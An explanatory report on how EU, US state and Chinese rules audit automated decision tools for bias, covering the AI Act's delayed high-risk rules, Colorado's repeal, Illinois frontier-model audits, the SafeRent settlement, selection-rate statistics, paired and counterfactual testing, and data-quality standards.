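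Both routes rely heavily on documents. Under internal control, the Act's name for self-assessment, the provider reviews its own files. Under the second route, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to monitor the quality system. It can also request the training and test data and further tests. The main advantage of the second route is that someone other than the provider reviews the documents and can refuse approval.

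Some older product safety laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, as long as the manufacturer has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. It also lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices start assessing the AI in them if regulators have already checked their independence and expertise, but these bodies must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. AI in machinery now follows the machinery rules instead, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028.

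The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other uses on the list without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Slow progress in setting up these bodies was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and sending them every hiring, credit and education tool would have made the shortage worse. Evidence on how well internal control works will not exist until companies have used it for some time.

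### Why the rules start in December 2027

The original start date for the uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which came into force six days before that date, moved it to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that the standards weren't ready. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would supervise the rules. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission first proposed a flexible date. The rules for Annex III would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies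 may again reach the deadline without finished standards. The regulation says only that the Commission should make sure the supporting measures are ready in time.

Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment of its proposal, on the grounds that the changes were technical, but it did estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since thousands of self-assessments against undefined criteria would have been hard to compare or enforce. But in the meantime, people applying for jobs and loans go without the protection they were due to get under the Act in 2026.

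Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that launches a CV tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without assessing it. Vendors rarely go that long without changing their software, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on what regulators regard as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

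### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Testing whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing, or at least estimating, the ethnicity of the people it was used on. EU privacy law normally prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data, which cover ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits. Sex and age are not among them, so comparing men and women is legally easier than comparing ethnic groups.

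The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, an employer could test a CV tool on its own applicants, and a public office could test software that scores permit applications. The exception already applies, although the main rules for high-risk systems do not.

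The conditions are strict:

- the processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be good enough
- the company must protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms and tight controls on access
- it must not pass the data to other parties or let them see it
- it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends
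- it must record why it needed the data.

According to Cooley, the Commission proposed a looser test than strict necessity for the wider group, but Parliament and the member states restored strict necessity. CCIA Europe welcomed the wider exception, while the European consumer organisation BEUC worried that it would cover all AI systems. The EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits, which is understandable because a file listing every job applicant's ethnicity could do great harm if it were leaked or misused.

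The wider exception removes a legal obstacle to testing but does not require the newly included companies to test. It also may not help outside auditors much. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would keep the raw data from an independent auditor, unless regulators treat an auditor under contract as part of the company. Without the data, the auditor would have to rely on the company's own calculations. Because of the deletion rule, an auditor who arrives after the company has corrected a bias may also be unable to repeat the test that revealed it.

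### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets all of its main duties under the law, including those on handling illegal content, informing users about advertising and recommendations, and properly assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society. The audit also covers any commitments the platform has made under official codes of conduct.

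The platform must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to relevant data and premises. An auditor is ineligible if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

The audit report must contain an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt its own report explaining how it will carry out the measures, or why it won't. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit report, although it may remove confidential information.

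This gives the public much more to read than a conformity assessment does, and the three-way opinion provides the clear determination that Lam and colleagues require of any audit. But the opinion concerns compliance with legal duties. For a recommendation algorithm, one of those duties is to assess the risk of harm, including harm to fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. A positive opinion would suggest that the platform had done this adequately, though the algorithm could still recommend different jobs to men and women.

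The two laws overlap when a platform builds an AI system into its service. The Omnibus makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. The Commission's AI Office supervises the system and can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. A chatbot inside a large social network could therefore face a yearly outside audit, while the vendor of a CV tool that thousands of employers use would do its own assessment.

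### Colorado's repeal

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law on AI that makes important decisions about people. Its 2024 act would have required companies using high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment when they started using one, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, according to Liu. Businesses criticised the act as too complex, and the AI company x.AI sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to start on 30 June, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The 2024 act will never take effect, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement passed its final votes by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

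Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. The law drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management programme, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Developers must still tell deployers what a tool is for, which categories of data they trained it on, as far as they know, and what its limitations are. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool and, after an unfavourable decision, explain within 30 days the part it played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and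 may not simply defer to the software.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The lawsuit could also delay enforcement. As of May 2026, a court had barred the attorney general from pursuing violations of the old law or its replacement that occur before the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling.

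The new rights could help someone whom a tool rejected because of a mistake in their file, but they are much less suited to finding bias. If a tool selects a smaller share of women than of men, each rejected woman can ask for an explanation and a review of her own case, but she cannot see the difference between the groups, and the law does not require the employer to look for it. Colorado's privacy rules still require companies that profile people for certain important decisions to disclose whether anyone has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, though a company could presumably comply by disclosing that nobody has.

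Other states have also preferred notices to audits. Connecticut's law on automated employment tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but leaves out the bias audit, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). But it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination, which gives employers a reason to test voluntarily. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers there must also notify employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but in June 2026 the state postponed the detailed rules on how to give that notice.

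An employer in Illinois therefore has good reason to measure selection rates, since it is liable for discriminatory outcomes even if it didn't know about them. The weakness of relying on liability is that someone has to suspect discrimination and bring a claim before anyone examines those rates.

### Illinois and the audit of frontier developers

Illinois requires independent audits of developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on such companies, but that Illinois is the first state to make them hire an outside auditor every year.

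The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For companies of this size, the publicity around a bad audit may well be a stronger incentive than the fine.

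The law covers what it calls "catastrophic risks", and Wilson Sonsini describes the auditor's task as assessing whether the developer complies with the law. Each large developer must write, publish and annually update a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, protects its models against intruders, and governs itself. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. Because developers write their own frameworks, they have some control over how hard the audit will be. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test by the date it promised, but a promise to take "appropriate" precautions is much harder to check and much easier to keep.

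A company could pass this audit with a model that gives women's CVs lower scores, because the auditor does not check for hiring bias. An employer that used the model to choose between applicants would be liable under the state's civil rights law, but neither the employer nor the developer would have to commission a bias audit.

### The SafeRent settlement

Courts can also impose a check on an algorithm without new legislation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* describes a lawsuit filed in May 2022 by two Black women who used public housing vouchers to help pay their rent. They sued SafeRent Solutions, a company that screens tenants for landlords. SafeRent gave each applicant a score between 200 and 800, based largely on credit and eviction records. The score did not account for the voucher, even though a public agency would pay most of the rent.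 The women claimed that this disadvantaged voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones, in breach of housing and civil rights law.

SafeRent argued that federal housing law did not apply to it, but the judge disagreed in July 2023 and let the main claims proceed. The company then agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, and the court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied any wrongdoing, so the case never established whether the score was discriminatory.

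The settlement also bars SafeRent, for at least five years, from giving landlords a score or an "approve" or "decline" recommendation for applicants with vouchers unless civil rights experts have validated the scoring model for fairness. Without that validation, it may supply only background information. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the tenants, describes the timing differently, saying that if SafeRent wants to use a new score after the five years, an independent organisation that the plaintiffs have agreed to must validate it.

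The plaintiffs' say in the choice of validator is unusual. An employer in New York, a large platform in the EU or a frontier developer in Illinois chooses its own auditor. Under this order, the plaintiffs can reject a validator they consider too friendly to the company. The order also bars the company from using the score on voucher holders until the score passes validation, a consequence that a New York bias audit lacks.

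However, the protection binds only one company, and Liu describes the validation as a one-time check, so nobody has to repeat it as the rental market changes. The agreement also excludes ordinary credit scores from the term "tenant screening score". Landlords can therefore presumably still reject a voucher holder for a poor credit score, which was a large part of the original complaint.

Another settlement, in June 2022, resolved a US government case over how Meta delivered housing advertisements. Liu reports that Meta had to send figures every four months to an independent reviewer, who compared them with numerical targets, and that a court oversaw the arrangement until June 2026.

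### The rules side by side

None of the laws in the table below sets numerical targets like those Meta accepted. Several require a company to measure or consider bias, but none specifies how large a gap between groups is too large.

| Law | Who is covered | Who checks | Criterion | Numerical limit on bias | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: personal information audit | Companies that handle personal data | The company, or an outside agency if the regulator orders it | Privacy rules, including "fair and impartial" automated decisions | None | Nothing required |
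| China: algorithm filing | Services that can influence public opinion | The company, then the internet regulator | Complete papers, including a self-assessment | None | Filing number and a public description |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometrics and products | Requirements on risk, data, oversight, accuracy and security | None | A database entry for most listed uses, but not the documentation |
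| EU: Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users | An independent auditor, every year | The platform's duties under the law | None | The audit report, minus confidential parts |
| New York City | Employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools | An independent auditor, every year | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | None | A summary of the results |
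| Colorado, from January 2027 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions | No audit | Notice, explanation and human review | None | Notices to the people affected |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Employers that use automated employment tools | No audit | Notice | None | Notices to applicants and employees |
| Illinois: SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor, every year | Duties concerning catastrophic risks | None; bias is outside the audit | The developer's framework, and audit results under the law's publication rules |

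## How do auditors measure bias?

New York City's law is the only one in that table that prescribes how to calculate bias, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selected people from each group, then divides one rate by another. Deciding whom to count is harder, as is working out how much chance or missing data could have affected the result.

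### Choosing the decision, the groups and the period

A typical employer filters CVs with software, then tests and interviews the people who remain. New York's audit covers only the software. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) points out that a model's results show who received a high ranking but not who was offered the job. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, looks first at the whole hiring process. Under its 1978 guidelines, officials don't usually examine a single stage if the overall result shows no adverse impact.

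An audit that measures each hiring stage separately can miss a larger overall gap. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, no single stage looks alarming, but a woman's chance of passing all three is only 73% of a man's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An audit that measures only the overall result can miss a biased tool if interviewers make up for its bias.

*The Rules of the City of New York* requires separate calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city's worked example uses seven racial and ethnic categories, so it has 14 combined groups. The city takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal report in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that report, which would leave the city using categories from a form that employers no longer file.

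The city's law does not specify what place or period the data must come from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work at the audit firm Eticas.ai, suspect that the applicants in some published audits were not New Yorkers, based on the population figures. They recommend using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. A longer period gives the auditor more applicants but may mix data from several versions of the tool.

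Combining figures for different jobs can distort the result even more. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and half of the women who apply for warehouse jobs, and a tenth of each for office jobs. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the warehouse, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the office, the tool selects 420 of the 1,000 men and 180 of the 1,000 women. There appears to be severe bias in the combined figures, although there is none within either job. Combining jobs can also hide a real gap, so an auditor should calculate the rates for each job first.

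### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking applicants is the most reliable way to learn their sex and race, although many leave the question blank. US employers collect these answers partly because the 1978 guidelines call for records by sex and race. In June 2026 a White House office extended its approval of this collection until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).

When applicants haven't stated their sex or race, an auditor can estimate it. First names usually indicate sex. For race, a common method combines the applicant's surname and address, using census figures for both. In a simplified case with two groups, suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one,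 a probability of 67%. The auditor can assign the applicant to the more likely group, or add two-thirds to the count of Black applicants and one-third to the count of white applicants. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is only roughly true.

When auditors have to guess which group people belong to, wrong guesses tend to make the gap between groups look smaller. For example, if an employer's tool selected 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 170 of 500 women (34%), the gap is six percentage points. If the auditor guesses sex from first names and gets 10% of the men and 10% of the women wrong, the "women" in the data include 100 men, and the "men" include 50 women. The measured gap shrinks to 4.6 points.

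That calculation assumes the mistakes are unrelated to how the tool treats people, but often they will be related. The method will probably guess that a Black applicant with a common English surname and an address in a mostly white suburb is white. If the tool also favours people from that suburb, the Black applicants the method identifies correctly will have done worse than Black applicants as a whole, and the gap between Black and white applicants will look larger than it is. An auditor should therefore test the guesses on people whose group is known, and report the error rate for each group.

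### From counts to rates

The same employer can serve to show the main calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool selected, here 0.40 for men and 0.34 for women. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

impact ratio = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, here 0.06, or six percentage points.

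The ratio and the gap can give different impressions. If a tool selects 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. If it selects 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is ten points but the ratio is 0.83. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. A tool that selects 98% of men and 96% of women has a selection ratio of 0.98, yet it rejects women twice as often as men.

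Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so 0.85 passes. The guidelines say a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in atypical applicants.

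The rule may soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the guidelines, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. New York's calculation doesn't depend on the rule, but rescinding it would leave readers without the usual benchmark for judging the ratio.

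### Could the gap be due to chance?

A tool that treated men and women alike would still rarely select them at exactly the same rate, just as a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly half the time. The usual check divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = (0.40 − 0.34) / √(0.38 × 0.62 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.3

Here 0.38 is the selection rate for all applicants, and 0.62 is the rejection rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The gap in this example is significant even though the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. At a much smaller employer, the ratio can fail the rule even though the gap is not significant.

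| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Women selected | 170 of 500 (34%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Demographic parity gap | 6 points | 20 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes | Fails |
| z | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No |

The small employer fails even though the evidence against it is much weaker. If it had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been 0.8 and it would have passed. The formula for z is only approximate with so few people, but the difference is also not significant under Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly.

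In the city's own worked example, the four-fifths rule and a significance test disagree twice. The tool selected 52% of 797 white applicants and 44% of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is statistically significant, with a z of about 2.6. Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 compared with white men, which fails the rule, but there are only 17 of them and the gap is not significant, with a z of about 0.9. The city's minimum requirements include neither a significance test nor a margin of error, so readers have to calculate these themselves.

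The four-fifths rule is especially unreliable when there are few applicants. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* concludes that it misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags practices that do not discriminate. For example, if 50 men and 50 women apply and each has a 50% chance of selection, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about a quarter of the time. If the tool selects women at three-quarters of the men's rate, it will still pass about 40% of the time.

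Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough data even a trivial gap is statistically significant. If a tool selects 40% of 100,000 men and 39.5% of 100,000 women, z is again about 2.3. US courts have used both approaches, which often produce opposite results. An auditor should report both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it.

Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 14 combined groups, the auditor compares 13 of them with the group that has the highest selection rate. If those comparisons were independent and each used a 5% significance threshold, an unbiased tool would still have almost a 50% chance of showing at least one "significant" gap. A simple correction divides the threshold by 13, but that makes real gaps harder to detect.

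A confidence interval is often more informative than a pass-or-fail result. For the large employer, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points for the gap and from about 0.74 to 0.98 for the ratio. The employer passed the four-fifths rule, but its true ratio could still be below 0.8.

### Why small groups defeat the calculation

To estimate a gap to within three percentage points, at rates like those of the large employer, an auditor needs about 2,000 people in each group:

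n = 1.96² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 0.03² ≈ 2,000

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

| People in each group | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±3 points |
| 500 | ±6 points |
| 100 | ±13 points |
| 25 | ±27 points |

When one group is small, enlarging the other reduces the margin of error only a little. With 25 women and 10,000 men, the margin is still about 19 points.

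Combined groups are often much smaller than this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's census table for New York lists only 1,607 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women in the city, so an auditor would not have 2,000 even if all of them applied to the same employer.

New York lets the auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their rate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this exception because it can exclude the people most vulnerable to bias. A percentage is also a poor test of whether there is enough data. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900. But one of the city's worked examples has only 168 applicants, so groups of four are just above 2% and stay in, even though one person's score can change their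 rate by 25 percentage points.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), proposes choosing the test according to the size of the group. Large groups get a standard test similar to the z calculation, and small groups get a Bayesian one, which starts from a range of plausible rates and narrows it as data come in. For each group, the method also gives the smallest gap that the data could reveal. When a group is too small to judge, as would be the case for many combined groups, the auditor can then report "too few people to tell" instead of "no bias found".

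### When applicants' sex or race is unknown

New York's auditors leave applicants of unknown sex or race out of the rates and report how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, work out how much those people could matter. They suppose that all of them belonged to one group, and that the tool either rejected or selected every one:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

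Suppose the large employer had another 100 applicants of unknown sex. If all were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 170/600 (0.28) if none were selected, or as high as 270/600 (0.45) if all were. The men's rate would stay at 0.40, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.13. The published ratio is 0.85, but the true ratio could be low enough to fail the four-fifths rule or high enough to show that the tool favours women.

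The employer will usually know which of the 100 the tool selected, even if it doesn't know their sex, but this helps only a little. If the tool selected 38 of them, the women's rate could still be between 0.72 and 1.03 times the men's, depending on which of the 100 were women. New York requires disclosure only of the number of applicants whose sex is unknown, so outsiders can't narrow the range even this much.

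Most New York audits lacked sex or race data for some applicants. In the audits that disclosed how many, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. That estimate is more realistic, but applicants who decline to state their race may well differ from those who do.

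### Tools that give scores

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. New York City defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. The auditor uses these rates to calculate the impact ratio as before.

The median is convenient because every set of scores has one, but employers rarely select half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women receive scores, and 500 of each are above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's. When the auditor knows the employer's cut-off, the share of each group above it is a much better measure. If different employers use different cut-offs, the auditor can report the ratio at several of them.

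Coarse scores are also a problem, because the scoring rate counts only people who score strictly above the median. If a tool awards one to five stars and more than half of the applicants get five, the median is five, nobody scores above it, and every group has a scoring rate of zero.

### Measuring mistakes

Selection rates don't show whether the tool chose the right people. To find out, the auditor needs to know which applicants were suitable. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it selects.

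Suppose 300 of the large employer's 1,000 male applicants and 150 of its 500 female applicants were suitable. The tool selected 240 of the suitable men and 105 of the suitable women. Its false negative rate is 20% for men and 30% for women, so a suitable woman is 1.5 times as likely as a suitable man to be rejected. It also selected 160 of the 700 unsuitable men and 65 of the 350 unsuitable women, which gives false positive rates of 23% and 19%. Ferrara describes a standard called equalized odds, which this tool would fail because it requires both error rates to be the same for every group.

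A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, regardless of group. If 70% of men who score 80 turn out to be suitable, but 85% of women with that score do, the tool underrates women. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and sometimes no tool could satisfy all of them.

Employers rarely learn whether the people they rejected would have done well, so they can compare scores with later performance only for the people they hired. Managers' ratings of those people may also be biased. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why New York chose the impact ratio, which doesn't require performance data, but they consider it misleading as the only measure of fairness. Lenders have a similar problem, since they learn about repayment only from the people they lend to.

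### Changing one attribute at a time

An auditor who can run the tool can test it directly by submitting the same CV twice, changing only a detail that signals sex or race, such as the first name. In this paired test, any consistent difference in the results must come from that detail.

This is an efficient test. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs under a man's name and again under a woman's. The tool makes the same decision on 930 of them, selects 45 only under the man's name and selects 25 only under the woman's. The gap is just two points, but it is significant:

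z = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) ≈ 2.4

With two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the gap would have to exceed four points to be significant, because the applicants would also differ in experience and education.

A paired test measures only the effect of what the auditor changed. If a tool marks people down for career breaks, it will lower the scores of both versions of a CV that includes one by the same amount and pass the test, even though more women than men have taken such breaks. The impact ratio would show this effect. Names can also suggest age or social class, so a careful auditor uses many names for each group.

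The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) replaces each person's protected traits and their close proxies, all at once, with the values for the most favoured group. It then scores the person again and flags any decision that changes. Barach tested it on two datasets that contain no hiring decisions: census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for selection, and COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal reoffending.

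On the census data, the size of the change in score identified the affected decisions with an accuracy of 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Flagging people by their group alone scored 0.672. The result is partly circular, because Barach defines an affected decision by the same re-scoring that the method uses to find one. More usefully, a reviewer who checked the top 5% of the list would find 55% of the people whose protected traits had counted against them. But correcting the flagged decisions did not make the groups' outcomes equal, because apparently neutral features such as education still carried some information about sex and race.

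Ferrara describes two other ways to look for hidden influence. In the first, the auditor removes the part of a ranking that legitimate qualifications can explain and checks whether the rest is still related to sex or race. In the second, the auditor measures how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains another model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model is reaching its decisions differently for different groups, even if their selection rates are equal. For the first approach, someone must decide which qualifications are legitimate, and an employer and a rejected applicant might disagree.

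### Testing screeners built on language models

Paired tests suit language models well because an auditor can change any part of a CV and have the model score it again. But the score can depend on the employer's instructions to the model as well as on the CV, so a result obtained with generic instructions may not hold for the employer's system. The auditor should therefore use the employer's actual instructions, settings and model version.

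A model can also give the same CV different scores on different runs, so the auditor has to repeat each test and average the results. Running 100 CVs ten times each gives more precise scores for those CVs, but the repeats don't count as extra applicants or show how the model would treat others. If the model ranks several CVs together, the auditor should shuffle them because their order may affect the outcome. If men's CVs always came first, for example, a preference for the first CV could look like a preference for men.

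As with simpler models, details other than the name can reveal an applicant's sex or race, so the auditor should also vary the college, the sports clubs and the phrasing.

### Getting by with fewer queries

This repetition can require very many queries, and a company may limit how many it will answer. The company may also worry that an auditor with enough answers could reconstruct its model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method called ALeBi that is meant to solve both problems.

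The auditor starts with a pool of realistic profiles and a set of candidate rules, each of which predicts how the model's decisions for people in different groups will compare. In each query, the auditor asks about one person from each group, and the company reveals only whether the model treated them equally and, if not, whom it favoured. The auditor discards every rule that predicted the wrong answer, then asks only about people on whom the remaining rules disagree. Finally, the auditor uses a surviving rule to estimate the largest gap in selection rates between any two groups. In theory, halving the error at most roughly doubles the number of queries this method needs, whereas it quadruples the number needed for simple sampling.

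Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on COMPAS and on small public datasets about students and German borrowers. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than those from simple sampling. Reconstructing the whole model could give the exact gap when it succeeded, but it exposed far more about the model. On COMPAS, ALeBi's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier query-saving method. Both errors are too small to matter in practice, so ALeBi's more important advantages are that it can compare more than two groups and reveals less of the model.

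The method can also work when a company falsifies some of its answers. In one experiment, the company could falsify answers with a probability of 40%. The auditor asked about several similar sets of people and took the most common answer, and the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But this works only if most of the answers are truthful. If a company substituted a fairer model for the whole audit, its answers would be consistent, and the auditor would accurately measure the substitute instead of the model the company actually uses.

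## How do auditors check the quality of data?

A tool can treat people unfairly because its developer trained it on poor data, so the EU and China also have rules for the data. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems such as hiring tools and focus mainly on whether the data suit the system's purpose. China's most detailed rules cover chatbots and other generative services, and they focus more on whether the content is permitted and whether the company obtained it lawfully.

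### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the AI Act's text on data as amended in July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Whether data meet these requirements depends on what the system is for and where people will use it. Records from city hospitals might work well for a tool used there but poorly for one meant for rural clinics. A provider can meet the requirements by combining datasets, so that one fills the gaps in another.

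The provider must also have procedures covering the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and remaining gaps. It must examine its assumptions about what the data measure, which is especially important. If the system doesn't learn from data, for example because experts wrote its rules by hand, these duties apply only to the data used to test it.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum scores for data quality, and the measures are supposed to come from European standards. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the planned standard prEN 18284 defines measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. A separate standard covers bias. Davenport (2025), head of the group writing both drafts, outlined them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* and marked the section on measures of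 bias "help welcomed".

Auditors can already use other guidance, such as QUAIDAL, a catalogue in which Germany's federal security office translates the Act's terms into building blocks, measures and metrics, according to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025). They can also use the international ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), covers the management of data quality but leaves out detailed methods. Part 2, which has the same main title, covers measures for 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, balance and similarity. The list can help auditors spot omissions, but they still have to decide which characteristics matter for a particular system and what results are too poor to accept.

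### What China requires

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, is China's main standard for generative services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers both data and tests of a model's answers. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must repeat the check after collecting the data, then filter everything it intends to use.

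An appendix suggests how to assess the result:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by hand | 4,000 items of each data type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Content, by software | 10% of each data type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Data the company collected itself | 1,000 items | Every item has a collection record |
| Data that others have declared off limits | 100 of those items | None |
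| Open-source datasets | 10% of the datasets | A licence or permission for each |
| Purchased data | 10% of the transactions | A contract, the seller's assurances and a record of the company's review for each |
| Users' own inputs | 10% or 1,000 items | The user's authorisation for each |
| Personal information | 4,000 items from all the data | Consent or another legal ground wherever it appears |

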